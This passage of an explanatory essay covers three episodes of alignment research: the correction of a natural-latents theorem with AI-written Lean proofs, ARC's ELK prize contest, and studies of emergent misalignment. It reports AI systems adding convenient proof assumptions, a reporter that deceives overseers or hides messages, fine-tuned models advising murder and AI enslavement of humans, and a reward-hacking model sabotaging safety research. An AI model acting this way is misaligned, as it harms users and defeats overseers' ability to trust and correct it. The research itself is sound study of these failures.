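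When the refutation appeared in the comments in mid-October, Wentworth and Lorell set aside the day to check it and posted updates as they went. At first they weren't sure that the flaw was fatal, but after looking at the code they agreed that it was a real problem. They then lowered the probabilities in one of the counterexamples to as little as 10^−91 and found that the errors could grow by any factor, so the result would still be false with a larger number in place of 9. Soon they were more than 80 percent sure that the flaw was fatal to "a pretty big chunk" of their theory.

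They worked in the open, which made the correction more useful to others. Readers could watch them propose a more general conjecture, see Lorell disprove it numerically, and then read a proof, worked out with a language model, of a narrower version. Gillen had been looking for counterexamples to the main theorem and hadn't found any, which suggested that only the proof was wrong.

### Repairs that didn't quite work

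On October 31 Lorell published a partial repair that measured errors by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is based on how far each of two distributions is from their average. Its square root behaves like ordinary distance, so Lorell could add up errors in the way that had failed for KL divergence. If the original errors are all equal, drawing a new latent makes them at most nine times as large, the same bound as in the failed result.

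This restored the first step of the August argument, but only for a different measure of error, and Lorell wasn't sure it was the right one. One reader objected that KL divergence is supposed to be asymmetric, because it measures the loss from using a false distribution in place of the true one, and that anyone who wishes it were symmetric is probably using the wrong tool. Another asked what this interpretation could mean when the probabilities are only someone's beliefs and neither distribution is the true one. A counterexample couldn't settle the disagreement, because it was about what the measure was for.

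Gillen and Harwood kept working on the original conjecture. In *Alfred Harwood's Shortform*, Harwood described two deterministic latents that are always available. One is a constant. You can work it out from either X or Y, so its only error is in mediation, and that error equals the information X and Y share. The other is a copy of X or of Y. A copy of X mediates perfectly, and its only error is the uncertainty about X that remains once you know Y.

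Suppose X and Y are fair coins that disagree 11 percent of the time. They share about half a bit of information, which is the total error of a constant latent. Knowing one coin leaves about half a bit of uncertainty about the other, which is the total error of a latent that copies one coin. A stochastic latent can do better. If Λ is a hidden fair coin, and X and Y each copy it with a 5.8 percent chance of a mistake, X and Y will disagree 11 percent of the time. Λ mediates perfectly, and its two redundancy errors are about 0.18 bits each, for a total of 0.36. If no deterministic latent has a total error below 0.5 bits, the best deterministic total is about 1.4 times the total for Λ.

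Gillen and Harwood searched by computer for the largest such ratio. They found ratios of up to about 1.82 for variables with two possible values and about 1.79 for variables with three. The searches were much less reliable for variables with more possible values, where the program often got stuck on latents that weren't the best available. They nearly had a proof for the special case in which X and Y are both fair coins.

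They also described proof strategies that had failed. One was to show that if both the constant and the copies have large errors, every stochastic latent must have fairly large errors. A commenter ruled this out in a few lines, using the strings that share their first k bits. If each string is 2k bits long, the constant and the copies all have errors of k bits, but the shared bits are a natural latent with no error. The comment could save other people from trying the same approach.

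The two had no promising leads left by January 2026. They suggested that an automated theorem prover might solve the problem within a year or two.

### A proof that nobody had read

The replacement proof took seven months. Lorell spent about a month trying different ways to get language models to write proofs in Lean, and published a working proof on August 11, 2026. Lorell proved that for any X and Y with finitely many possible values, there is a deterministic latent whose total error is at most 1,771 times that of any stochastic latent. The new latent is a function of X and Y, and the theorem is stronger than the one Lorell had originally wanted.

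Other people had been trying the same thing. One reader had spent about two weeks prompting Anthropic's Fable model in the background. The model claimed a similar result with a large multiple, but when the reader asked for a formal proof, it found and fixed flaws dozens of times. The reader gave up after another week, unable to tell how much of the work was real. Lean made the difference between that attempt and Lorell's clear because it accepts only complete proofs.

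Lorell didn't write out the argument in ordinary prose, and joked that it was "not suitable for even impolite human company". He hadn't gone through its details closely. When someone asked why such a simple statement was so hard to prove, he said he had no idea and hoped a simpler proof would help. Independent researchers therefore had good reason to believe the theorem but had learned little about why it was true. The mathematicians who checked the Coq proof of the fifth Busy Beaver number understood their result better, because much of that proof came from methods that volunteers had already explained to one another.

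This matters more for natural latents than for a problem where people only want the answer. Wentworth and Lorell had been pleased with the false proof partly because it seemed to give them new insight into how natural latents work.

### Checking what the AI had proved

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but not that the statement is the one people care about. For example, if the file had assumed that X and Y are independent, they would share no information, so a constant latent would have no errors. Lean would have accepted the proof, but the theorem would have been easy to prove and useless. A person writing a proof by hand would probably notice such an assumption, but one reader reported seeing AI models add assumptions to make their work easier.

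That reader had done the most convincing check. Before Lorell's post appeared, they had written their own formal statement of the conjecture in Lean, without using AI. They then used Lorell's files to prove their statement, adding a little code to connect the two versions. They also ran the result through a checker designed to resist deliberate attempts to fool Lean. If Lorell's statement had contained a convenient extra assumption, it almost certainly wouldn't have implied the reader's. The reader could therefore accept the theorem without trusting anything an AI had written.

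Someone else asked two AI models to look for tricks in the proof and compare it with the intended theorem, and both approved it. This is weaker evidence because, as another reader pointed out, a model that reads AI-written text may pick up the same way of thinking, including a willingness to cheat.

A later extension showed that the concern was realistic even without any cheating. With help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6, a contributor who knew the subject proved a version for any number of observable variables, read through the formal definitions and was happy with them. The contributor then realized that the formal statement, though correct, covered only latents that you can work out from all the variables but one. The intended theorem required that you can work them out from any single variable, which is stricter. The contributor soon added proofs for that version and the cases in between.

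### Lowering the multiple

A multiple of 1,771 is too large to be very useful. Suppose X and Y share 8 bits of information, and each also has at least 8 bits that can't be learned from the other. A constant latent then has a total error of only 8 bits. The theorem guarantees a latent with a smaller error only if the stochastic errors add up to less than 8/1,771, or about 0.0045 bits. If the multiple were 2, they could add up to almost 4 bits.

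Readers began to lower the multiple almost at once. A proof made with Fable brought it down to 698, and a later one to 96, which raises the limit in this example to 0.083 bits. Because Lean checked each proof, contributors could build on Lorell's files without first understanding them, much as the Busy Beaver volunteers could accept work from strangers. Someone also opened a prediction market on how low the multiple would be by the end of September.

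Others worked on the lower bound. Lorell's computer searches had suggested that the true value was about 1.838, but a contributor produced a Lean proof that it is at least 1.948, so the searches had missed the worst cases, although not by much. The true value is between 1.948 and 96, and Lorell expects it to be between about 2 and 5. He thinks proving a bound close to the true value would probably explain much more than proving a loose one, because a bound of 500 can be proved by methods that have little to do with why the true value is, say, 2.

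In the same discussion, one contributor disliked that the theorem limits only the sum of the errors. They proposed a stronger version, in which the deterministic latent must mediate at least as well as the stochastic one. Another reader, who said the mathematics was over their head, quickly refuted it by posting a counterexample from Claude Opus 5.

The counterexample again uses two fair coins that usually agree. The stochastic latent reveals X with 1 percent probability and otherwise reveals nothing. It mediates slightly better than a constant, so the proposed rule excludes the constant. If the coins disagree 11 percent of the time, every other deterministic latent has redundancy errors of at least 0.5 bits, which is 100 times the stochastic latent's 0.005 bits. Lowering the 1 percent probability raises this ratio without limit. The contributor agreed that the stronger version was false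 and began looking at a weaker one.

### What the mistake cost

The error had the clearest effect on the September 2025 paper. Wentworth and Lorell considered their earlier paper on stochastic natural latents mediocre because every result came with an awkward qualification. Once they believed that a stochastic latent always implied a deterministic one, they rewrote the paper around deterministic latents. They wrote in the forum version of *Natural Latents* that they could now do this without losing generality, but later added a note that the proof was wrong and the problem was still open.

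The paper's theorems still hold because they assume the deterministic conditions and don't use the false result, but the paper lost some of its scope. For eleven months, someone who found a stochastic natural latent in real data had no proof that a deterministic one of comparable quality existed. Even now, the proven multiple is too large to help unless the errors are very small.

The false proof stood for only about eight weeks, so Wentworth and Lorell hadn't had time to build much on it. The damage could have been much worse if it had stood longer, because they had planned to largely abandon stochastic latents and expected the theorem to be "foundational for basically all of our work" on the subject.

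### How much this says about the network

People who didn't work with Wentworth and Lorell corrected the error quickly and publicly, without having to wait for an editor, and Wentworth and Lorell thanked those who had proved them wrong. However, someone had tagged Harwood in a discussion of the bounty, and Dovetail had given Gillen and Harwood a reason to spend weeks on the proof. Without Dovetail's project, the error might have lasted much longer, since ordinary forum readers had missed it.

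Wentworth and Lorell thank the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund for supporting their paper, and the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency paid for Harwood's part of the January work. The forum was the venue, and models from commercial AI companies made the new proof possible. Wentworth and Lorell chose the question themselves, so it owes more to independent research than a question set by a company would.

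Mistakes on this question were also unusually easy to correct. Once two people had agreed on the definitions, anyone could calculate an error, find a counterexample or run a proof through Lean without sharing Wentworth's intuitions about alignment. The choice of definitions was harder to check. The dispute over which measure of error to use faded once Lorell had a proof for KL divergence, although nobody had shown that KL divergence was the right choice.

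It is also unclear how well the definitions fit the original problem. Alice and Bob have to make the same predictions about X and Y and agree on how to divide the world into those two parts, but an AI system more capable than its overseers would often make better predictions than they do. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that even if a translation exists, the agents still have to work out which words refer to which latents. A smaller multiple wouldn't help with either problem.

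People who worked on the theorem disagreed about its importance. In 2025, Wentworth and Lorell treated it as the main obstacle to their research. A year later, one of the most active contributors to the Lean work doubted that it mattered much to the wider program, which studies why different minds might arrive at the same concepts. This contributor had used a lot of AI computing on the problem, but not much of their own time, and called it "a fun challenge".

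## The ELK contest: an open call for solutions with cash prizes

Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for the proof of a stated theorem, so entrants could tell whether they had earned it. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Paul Christiano's nonprofit, offered much larger prizes for work on a problem where nobody could be sure of recognizing a solution. It asked for ways to train an AI system to honestly report information it has that its overseers can't see, which ARC calls eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). ARC received 197 proposals and gave out $274,000, but none of the proposals solved the problem.

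### A diamond and a camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system operates the vault's machinery in ways too complicated for people to follow. One part, the predictor, takes a possible plan and predicts what the vault's camera will show. The system then carries out a plan whose predicted video looks good to people. A plan that keeps the diamond safe produces a good video, but so does one that lets a thief take the diamond and leave a photograph of it in front of the lens.

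To predict the second video correctly, the predictor must represent internally that the photograph will be there. ARC wanted to train another component, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer simple questions about the vault. People could train it on cases where they were sure of the answers, but two very different reporters would answer those cases correctly. The direct translator puts what the predictor represents into human terms. The human simulator predicts what a person watching the video would believe and answers with that.

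| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it openly | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it and leaves a photograph | Diamond | No | Yes |

Both reporters get the first two cases right. The third case would distinguish them, but people who saw only the video would label it wrongly, and training on their label would reward the human simulator.

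Better-informed labelers wouldn't remove the difficulty. If AI assistants taught people to spot photographs, the human simulator could imitate those better-informed people and would still be wrong about any trick they missed. ARC therefore suspected that a solution would have to examine both a reporter's answers and how it arrives at them.

### How a proposal wins and still fails

ARC treats its research as a game between a builder, who proposes a training method, and a breaker, who describes a situation in which the method would produce a dishonest reporter. The situation can be unlikely as long as it is possible, but the reporter's answer must be clearly wrong about something as plain as whether a diamond is in a room.

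Christiano and colleagues chose this demanding standard because they feared a method that works on human-level AI might fail soon afterward, leaving too little time to find another. The standard also let them reject ideas quickly without running experiments. One reader objected that it excludes the most promising solutions. Many models can fit the same data, so the reader argued that a solution has to assume something about the model's structure. A method that must work for every possible model can't make such an assumption.

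ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* (2022) required entrants to handle every counterexample ARC had already described. ARC promised $5,000 for any proposal that forced the judges to find a new counterexample, and $50,000 for a proposal it hadn't considered that either seemed promising enough or took a new idea to refute.

Sam Marks, then a graduate student in mathematics, won for a proposal that is easy to follow. Suppose a thief raises a screen in front of the camera that shows a film of the diamond. In a series of attempts, the screen takes one second to go up, then half a second, then a quarter, and so on. The camera catches it on the first nine attempts, but on the tenth it goes up between two frames. Almost nothing has changed in the vault between the ninth attempt and the tenth, so the direct translator gives almost the same answers about both. The human simulator abruptly switches from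 "the diamond is gone" to "the diamond is safe". The game then goes like this:

1. The builder proposes penalizing a reporter if its answers change a lot when the predictor's internal state has barely changed.
2. The breaker supposes that the predictor stores what it has worked out as sentences. "The diamond is in the vault" and "the diamond is not in the vault" differ by one word, so the penalty falls on the honest reporter. The human simulator may change its answers more smoothly, and training would then favor it.
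3. The builder suggests making the predictor describe the world in a way that avoids such jumps.
4. The breaker replies that the world itself has jumps. A slight change in a ball's momentum can put it somewhere completely different a few seconds later.

ARC knew of no definition of a small change that avoided these problems. The counterexample could save the next person from spending a month on the simple version of the idea. But the breaker had shown only that this proposal didn't provide the guarantee ARC was looking for. Real predictors may not store sentences, so the penalty might still help with an actual neural network.

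### What people sent in

ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* (2022) reports that the judges considered 30 proposals from 25 people in the first round and awarded $70,000. It counts eight winners but names seven, apparently because Jacob Hilton is listed twice. Marks received the largest award, $20,000. ARC's *ELK prize results* (2022) reports that by the end of the contest there were 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000. The 32 prizes averaged about $7,800, and nobody won $50,000.

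An earlier contest, the AI Alignment Prize, drew a much smaller response. Its four rounds between 2017 and 2019 attracted 40, 37, 12 and 10 entries. Its organizers thought it lacked prestige and took too much of their time to run.

ARC's judges found some new tricks and counterexamples among the ELK entries, and the quality surprised them. But most entries explored approaches the judges had already considered, and the proposals resembled one another more than the judges had expected. ARC lists 28 people or teams under the approaches that won prizes, and 16 of them had versions of the same idea.

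That idea was to reward a reporter for being useful to another AI. An honest answer contains information about what is happening in the vault, so the second AI could use it for a task such as guessing the predictor's internal state. But a reporter could also hide information in false answers, for example through its choice of words. Proposals that failed this way got only an honorable mention. The prizewinners blocked the easy ways of doing this, often by restricting the possible answers and checking them for consistency. To break these proposals, ARC had to assume that a reporter could encode its message in the details of an imaginary world that fit the video.

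The case for decentralized research depends on different research directions failing for different reasons. When sixteen proposals fail for much the same reason, researchers have tested something closer to one idea than sixteen.

### Who won

ARC published the winners' names without their employers, so its lists don't show how many were independent. At least seven of the people it named worked for organizations already involved in alignment. Victoria Krakovna, Vikrant Varma, Ramana Kumar and Mary Phuong were at DeepMind, Hilton was at OpenAI, Abram Demski was at MIRI, and Nate Thomas was at Redwood Research. Others came from outside the field, including Adam Jermyn, an astrophysicist. Jermyn and Marks later joined Anthropic.

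Holden Karnofsky, a member of ARC's board, wrote in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* that the contest existed mostly to find researchers for ARC to hire. At the time, ARC consisted of Christiano and Mark Xu. Hilton later joined and was its vice president of research by 2026. That is a good recruiting outcome, although Hilton was an OpenAI researcher and probably didn't need a contest to get ARC's attention.

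Karnofsky also entered. He was then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, had almost no formal technical education and had never written machine learning code. After 10 to 15 hours of reading the report and looking for ideas, he still didn't think he was clearly on track for a prize. After another 10 to 15 hours, he had proposals that would have won $15,000 if his seat on the board hadn't made him ineligible.

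Karnofsky was less of an outsider than his education suggests. He had discussed AI safety with Christiano at length, and the ELK report gives him special thanks for his comments. Even so, 20 to 30 hours is very little time to catch up with the research on a problem. He managed it because the prizes were for proposals that needed a new counterexample, which was far short of a solution. He wasn't excited about his proposals as progress on alignment, but he thought he had achieved his goal of understanding the report well enough to "nitpick it".

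### Why open calls work better in industry

Companies have had considerable success using open calls. Lakhani, Jeppesen and colleagues (2007), in *The Value of Openness in Scientific Problem Solving*, studied 166 problems that 26 firms had posted on InnoCentive, a website that offers prizes for solutions. Most of the firms had already tried to solve the problems themselves. Outsiders solved about 30 percent of the problems.

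*Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (Jeppesen and Lakhani, 2009) looked at who won. More than 12,000 scientists had expressed interest in the problems. People were more likely to produce a winning solution when the problem was further from their own field, and women did significantly better than men. The paper attributes both results to the fresh approaches of people outside a field or its establishment. It also describes a physicist who used principles from electromagnetism to solve another firm's chemical engineering problem. But the scientists chose which problems to attempt, so the study doesn't show that a physicist picked at random would do better than a chemist.

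Jeppesen and Lakhani think this kind of search needs a clear criterion for success. Their historical example is the prize of up to £20,000 that the British Parliament offered in 1714 for a way to find longitude at sea. Isaac Newton, who advised the judges, insisted only astronomical methods could work, but John Harrison, a carpenter and clockmaker, solved the problem with a clock. Parliament had specified how accurate a method had to be, so a voyage could test Newton's claim.

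ELK had no test equivalent to the voyage. A judge can reject a proposal by finding a counterexample, but failing to find one doesn't show that the proposal works. Judges also had to understand an unfamiliar idea before they could assess it fairly. When the results were discussed, one entrant argued that ARC had dismissed a proposal with a counterexample that didn't apply. Christiano exchanged several replies with the entrant before realizing that he had been looking at a different proposal by the same person. He agreed that the one the entrant meant looked more promising than proposals that hidden messages could defeat, then sketched a new counterexample that he admitted wasn't yet a formal description. ARC had already apologized for inconsistent standards and said it didn't have time to correct its mistakes.

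The way ARC presented the problem may also have weakened the outsiders' advantage. InnoCentive's solvers could bring a method from their own field and ignore how the company had approached the problem, but ELK entrants had to begin with a long report that set out the vocabulary, several failed strategies and a list of obstacles. That shared starting point probably led many of them to the same next idea.

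### What became of ELK

One reader of *ELK First Round Contest Winners* hoped ARC would publish the proposals so that people could build on one another's ideas. ARC instead published summaries of the main approaches and their counterexamples, which covered about 90 percent of the submissions, and encouraged entrants to post the full versions themselves. Some did, including members of the DeepMind team. The summaries are a useful record of what doesn't work, but they omit details that might matter to someone trying to repair a proposal.

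In December 2021, ARC hoped to make significant progress within a year, either toward a solution or toward a clear sense of why the problem was hard. After the contest, one of its researchers wrote that nine months of work had mostly ruled out a simple trick as a solution, and guessed that the chance of solving the whole problem was perhaps one in three. ARC's next major paper was about estimating quantities by assuming they are unrelated until someone finds a connection, which ARC described as central to its approach to ELK.

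By 2026 ARC was mainly trying to estimate how a neural network will behave by analyzing its internal workings. Mechanistic anomaly detection is the part of this research closest to ELK. In the vault example, it would mean understanding that the predictor normally predicts an image of a diamond because a diamond is there, then flagging any case where it predicts the same image for another reason. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) says that this work is mostly on hold and that nobody has yet turned the hope behind it into a precise conjecture.

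Some contest entrants proposed recognizing the human simulator by its resemblance to a model of human behavior. ARC answered that a reporter's workings could be too scrambled for anyone to recognize. ARC now plans to watch networks during training, partly because a finished network might be scrambled in the same way.

Christiano returned to run ARC in August 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he gave the organization about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He also thought that if the approach was going to fail, ARC had a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

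### Contests with a score

Some later contests still relied on judges' opinions. In 2023, Open Philanthropy awarded first prizes of $50,000 for essays that bore on its own views about AI, rather than for solutions to a set problem. By contrast, *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) offers prizes for a task that a computer can score, and describes ARC's earlier prizes as "more pedagogical or less central to our agenda".

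Entrants receive the numerical weights of a randomly generated neural network and must estimate its average output on random inputs, using a limited amount of computation. The obvious method is sampling, or running the network on many inputs and averaging the results. ARC hoped for methods that work out the average from the weights, because sampling could miss a dangerous behavior that appears once in a billion inputs.

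The best methods in Phase 1, which carried $50,000 in prizes, tended to be variations on sampling. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* explains that the organizers made the networks wider and shallower for the $100,000 second phase to give other methods a better chance. AIcrowd, which hosts the contest, closed submissions on October 17. The objective score settled which entry was best but didn't fully capture what ARC wanted to learn, so ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* set aside $10,000 in the first phase and $20,000 in the second for methods that improve understanding, with ARC as the judge.

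The contest produced some cumulative work. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey written with a language model's help, found that three teams had tested their ideas on datasets another participant released during the competition. Five participants had measured the same barrier to one of ARC's favored methods in different ways. One write-up traced several discouraging results to a sign error in a standard formula, so other entrants could recheck an idea they might have abandoned.

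But the leaders published nothing. Their errors were roughly 100 times smaller than the best in any public write-up. They may have found a much better method, or they may have matched random errors in the official answers, which the organizers had estimated by sampling. The survey's author thought that prizes for high scores encouraged entrants to keep their methods private. An open contest with an objective test can therefore find a good answer without producing anything other researchers can build on.

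Another contest in 2026 came closer to ELK's original question. According to EleutherAI, a research group that took part, 19 teams competed in July for a share of $50,000 by building AI lie detectors. The organizers can score a detector because they know which answers are lies. In the vault example, this is like testing a reporter only on the first two rows of the table, where people already know whether the diamond is there. A detector could therefore win the contest and still fail in cases like the third row.

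## Emergent misalignment: an experimental finding passed between small groups and labs

The ELK judges had to argue about hypothetical AI systems because nobody could build one to test a proposal on. Emergent misalignment is much easier to study, because someone with a few hundred examples and access to a language model can look for the effect in an afternoon. Researchers began to reproduce, explain and correct the finding within months of its publication in February 2025.

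### A model trained to write insecure code

After a company has trained a language model on an enormous amount of text, the company or its customers can fine-tune it by training it a little more on a small set of examples. Jan Betley and seven co-authors fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw and no warning about it. For example, a user might ask for a function that copies a file, and the code would copy it but also let anyone on the computer change the copy.

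In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) report that their fine-tuned GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time, as they expected. They also asked it eight questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. It sometimes answered that AI should enslave humans, and it advised a user who was tired of her husband to have him killed. Another AI model scored the answers for harm. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time, and the original GPT-4o never did. When they fine-tuned the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50 percent.

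The eight questions tended to bring out the effect. On a larger set, GPT-4o's rate was 5.9 percent, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025).

Betley and colleagues trained three kinds of comparison model to rule out simpler explanations.

| Fine-tuned on | Explanation it tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Secure code | Any fine-tuning on code has this effect | No similar misbehavior |
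| The same insecure code, but the user asks for it, for example to teach a class | Insecure code has this effect in any context | No similar misbehavior |
| Answers that comply with harmful requests | The model has just stopped refusing | Complies with harmful requests, but doesn't misbehave broadly |

The second comparison is the most informative because only the request changed. Betley and colleagues concluded that the apparent intent behind the answers made the difference. Code that secretly endangers the user looks like the work of someone malicious, and the model apparently learned to be malicious in general.

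### How much of the discovery was luck

Betley came across this by accident. His group had been studying whether models can describe habits they pick up in training, and he had gone back to a failed experiment to see whether a model could report that it wrote insecure code. In his forum post *Finding Emergent Misalignment*, Betley recalls asking the model how aligned it was with human values, though he doesn't know why he asked. It rated itself much lower than the original model had rated itself. He told his wife, the computer scientist Anna Sztyber-Betley, who suggested asking the model for a napalm recipe. It refused, but when they asked for its thoughts about humans and AI, one of its answers was clearly malicious.

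Betley thinks they were very lucky. The effect is very weak with 2,000 training examples instead of 6,000, so they would probably have missed it with a smaller dataset. The final wording of the question about humans and AI produces a misaligned answer only about 5 percent of the time. At that rate, someone who asked it five times would have a 23 percent chance of seeing at least one.

The result also surprised people who had thought about alignment for years. Owain Evans, who supervised the project, said in an exchange quoted in *On Emergent Misalignment* that the researchers his group surveyed before publishing had not expected it.

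### Who the authors were

Only one of the original eight authors, Nathan Labenz, was unaffiliated. He contributed to discussions but was not among the five people who made the datasets and ran the experiments. Betley and Evans worked at Truthful AI, a small nonprofit that Evans started in Berkeley in 2022, and Evans was also affiliated with the University of California, Berkeley. Niels Warncke was at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a nonprofit in London. Sztyber-Betley was at the Warsaw University of Technology, Daniel Tan at University College London, Xuchan Bao at the University of Toronto, and Martín Soto at UK AISI. Megha Srivastava of Stanford University joined for the 2026 version.

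Truthful AI is close to the borderline case of a small nonprofit whose staff choose their own questions. Open Philanthropy funded Betley and Evans, Tan contributed as a MATS fellow, and OpenAI provided computing credits. The finding therefore came from a loose network of small groups, but not from independent researchers in the strict sense.

### Smaller models and cleaner data

Betley had used GPT-4o partly because the effect was much weaker in the open-weight models he tried, whose parameters anyone can download. The weaker effect was a problem for researchers outside OpenAI, who can send GPT-4o questions and training data but can't examine its internals.

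MATS fellows solved this problem in June 2025 with *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, by Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues. The title refers to species such as fruit flies, which biologists study because they are cheap and convenient. The group made three new datasets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. Betley and colleagues report that these datasets produced misalignment rates of up to 40 percent and worked in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters, small enough to run on an ordinary laptop.

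The fellows also produced the effect by changing very little of a model. Fine-tuning usually adjusts large tables of numbers. They used a rank-1 adapter, which limits the change in a table to the product of one column of numbers and one row. For a table with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, that leaves 10,000 numbers to adjust instead of 25 million, so researchers have far less to search through for the cause. In the same month, the forum post *Emergent Misalignment on a Budget* reported a similar result from training a single layer of an open-weight model.

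By August 2025, one person could add a result in an afternoon. *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?*, from that month, reports one such experiment, in which a small OpenAI model was fine-tuned on 200 harmless answers about excrement, such as advice to buy a litter box for a new cat. The model then occasionally gave harmful answers, including a suggestion to mix household cleaning products.

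Evans replied in the comments that he couldn't tell what the graph showed. He added that even fine-tuning on harmless data can produce 1 to 2 percent misaligned answers, and suggested a comparison with ordinary answers to the same questions. The author ran it and found that the ordinary answers caused less harm. He or she admitted that the comparison wasn't quite fair, because the model had initially given the excrement answers a lower probability, so training had changed it more. Another reader then tried answers in mystical language. The model gave these an even lower probability at the start, but they caused less misalignment, so the size of the change probably isn't the whole explanation. These were quick tests on one small model, but within one comment thread a stranger's result got expert criticism, a better control and a follow-up experiment.

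### What OpenAI found inside GPT-4o

OpenAI could study the original model from the inside. In June 2025, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to concepts people can recognize. Theirs had 2.1 million features. They narrowed these down as follows:

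1. They compared each feature's activity before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, and kept 1,000 that had increased.
2. They strengthened each of these in the original GPT-4o to see whether it would misbehave, and kept the 10 with the strongest effect.
3. They weakened those 10 in the misaligned models, which reduced the misbehavior.
4. They looked at the kinds of text that activated the 10 features.

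The feature that controlled misalignment most strongly seemed to represent a toxic persona. Wang and colleagues concluded that GPT-4o had learned from its original training text to imitate many kinds of character, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthened the unpleasant ones.

Wang and colleagues also ruled out the explanation that fine-tuned models might just be copying subtle traces of malice in their training answers. In most earlier experiments, those answers came from an AI model that someone had told to give bad ones. Wang and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own answers and gets only a score for each. Rewarding wrong answers still made OpenAI's o3-mini broadly misaligned. A score contains very little information about how to be malicious, so the model probably had some representation of malice already. In its written reasoning, the model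 sometimes mentioned taking on a "bad boy persona".

### Inoculation prompting

In the comparison where users asked for insecure code, requesting the bad behavior during training had kept the model from becoming malicious. This also suggested a remedy, known as inoculation prompting. Two groups developed the idea separately and learned of each other too late to merge their projects, but they agreed to use the same name and publish together. Their papers, both called *Inoculation Prompting*, came out in October 2025.

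Most members of the first group worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk, and two, Tan and Warncke, had helped find emergent misalignment. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Tan, Woodruff and colleagues began with a harmless example, fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on Spanish answers written in capital letters. When every training example included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, often still in capitals. The instruction already made the model answer in Spanish during training, so training changed its usual language less.

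They then added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the insecure code examples. When tested without that instruction, the fine-tuned model still wrote insecure code but almost never gave misaligned answers to other questions. The same instruction worked on two other datasets. A similar-looking instruction that didn't mention the flaws in the code did not have this effect, so the meaning of the instruction mattered.

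The second group consisted of two Anthropic Fellows, five MATS participants, two Anthropic employees and one person each from Constellation and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar et al., 2025) used small open-weight models and tested whether a model would still learn the useful part of its training. In one test, the training data contained programs that cheated by passing only the test shown in the question. Models trained on this data with an instruction to cheat went on to cheat less and solve more problems correctly than models trained without the instruction. But in another test, changing "Behave as if" to "Respond as if" made the instruction much less effective.

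The overlap wasted some effort, but it was also close to a replication, since the groups used different models and tasks and reached the same conclusion.

Both groups had tested only fine-tuning on fixed examples, and Anthropic extended the idea to reinforcement learning. In the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans described a model that Anthropic had trained in a way that let it learn to cheat on programming tasks. The model became more broadly misaligned and tried to sabotage a real safety research project when Anthropic used it there. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that standard corrective training made the model behave well in conversation but not in programming. Anthropic then tested inoculation prompts that told the model during training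 that cheating was allowed.

An AI company's decision to test an idea in its own training is better evidence that the idea is useful than a citation is. But Anthropic employees had helped write one of the two papers, so the company was not fully independent of the research.

Later work found that inoculation prompting can hide misbehavior. Tan and colleagues had already noticed that the instruction "You write secure code" could bring the misbehavior back. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that inoculated GPT-4.1 models also misbehaved under other system prompts, including benign ones. A forum post, *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, examined seven setups and argued that some of the apparent benefit comes from models showing what they learned only when the prompt resembles their training prompts. Varying the instruction's wording during training reduced this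 dependence on the prompt but also brought back some of the bad behavior.

### Corrections in 2026

*Nature* published the original finding in January 2026, nine months after receiving it. By then, Betley and colleagues could cite many follow-up studies. Most later work has confirmed the effect. For example, *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (October 2026) found rates of 27 to 35 percent in models trained on medical, financial and sports advice. But other researchers have corrected claims about how large the effect is, what causes it and how easily developers can reverse it.

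Wang and colleagues at OpenAI had found that about 200 harmless examples were enough to make a misaligned model behave again. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) initially found that an open-weight model recovered after only 40 examples of good financial advice and then resisted attempts to misalign it again. They then noticed that the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When they made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and they could misalign the model again. OpenAI used a different model and different data, so this doesn't refute its result, but anyone who relies on a quick repair should now check whether answer length explains the recovery.

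Measurement is another weak point, because nearly all these studies use an AI model to judge the answers. The forum post *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* applied stricter criteria, excluding answers that drifted into fiction or merely gave mediocre medical advice. It then found only traces of misalignment in its own models trained on finance and fiction.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found a way to predict which questions would bring out the effect. They used the model's internal activity before fine-tuning to measure how similar each of 822 questions was to the training examples. Questions closer to the examples tended to get more malicious answers after fine-tuning, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance from the examples and malice. That figure somewhat overstates the relationship because they averaged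 the questions in small groups and reported the best layer of each model, although the pattern held across many layers.

They also rewrote the datasets in a different format without changing their content, for instance by turning medical advice into computer code. This cut misalignment by about half on average. If the model were only learning that it should be evil, the format shouldn't matter so much.

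### What outsiders could do and what took a lab

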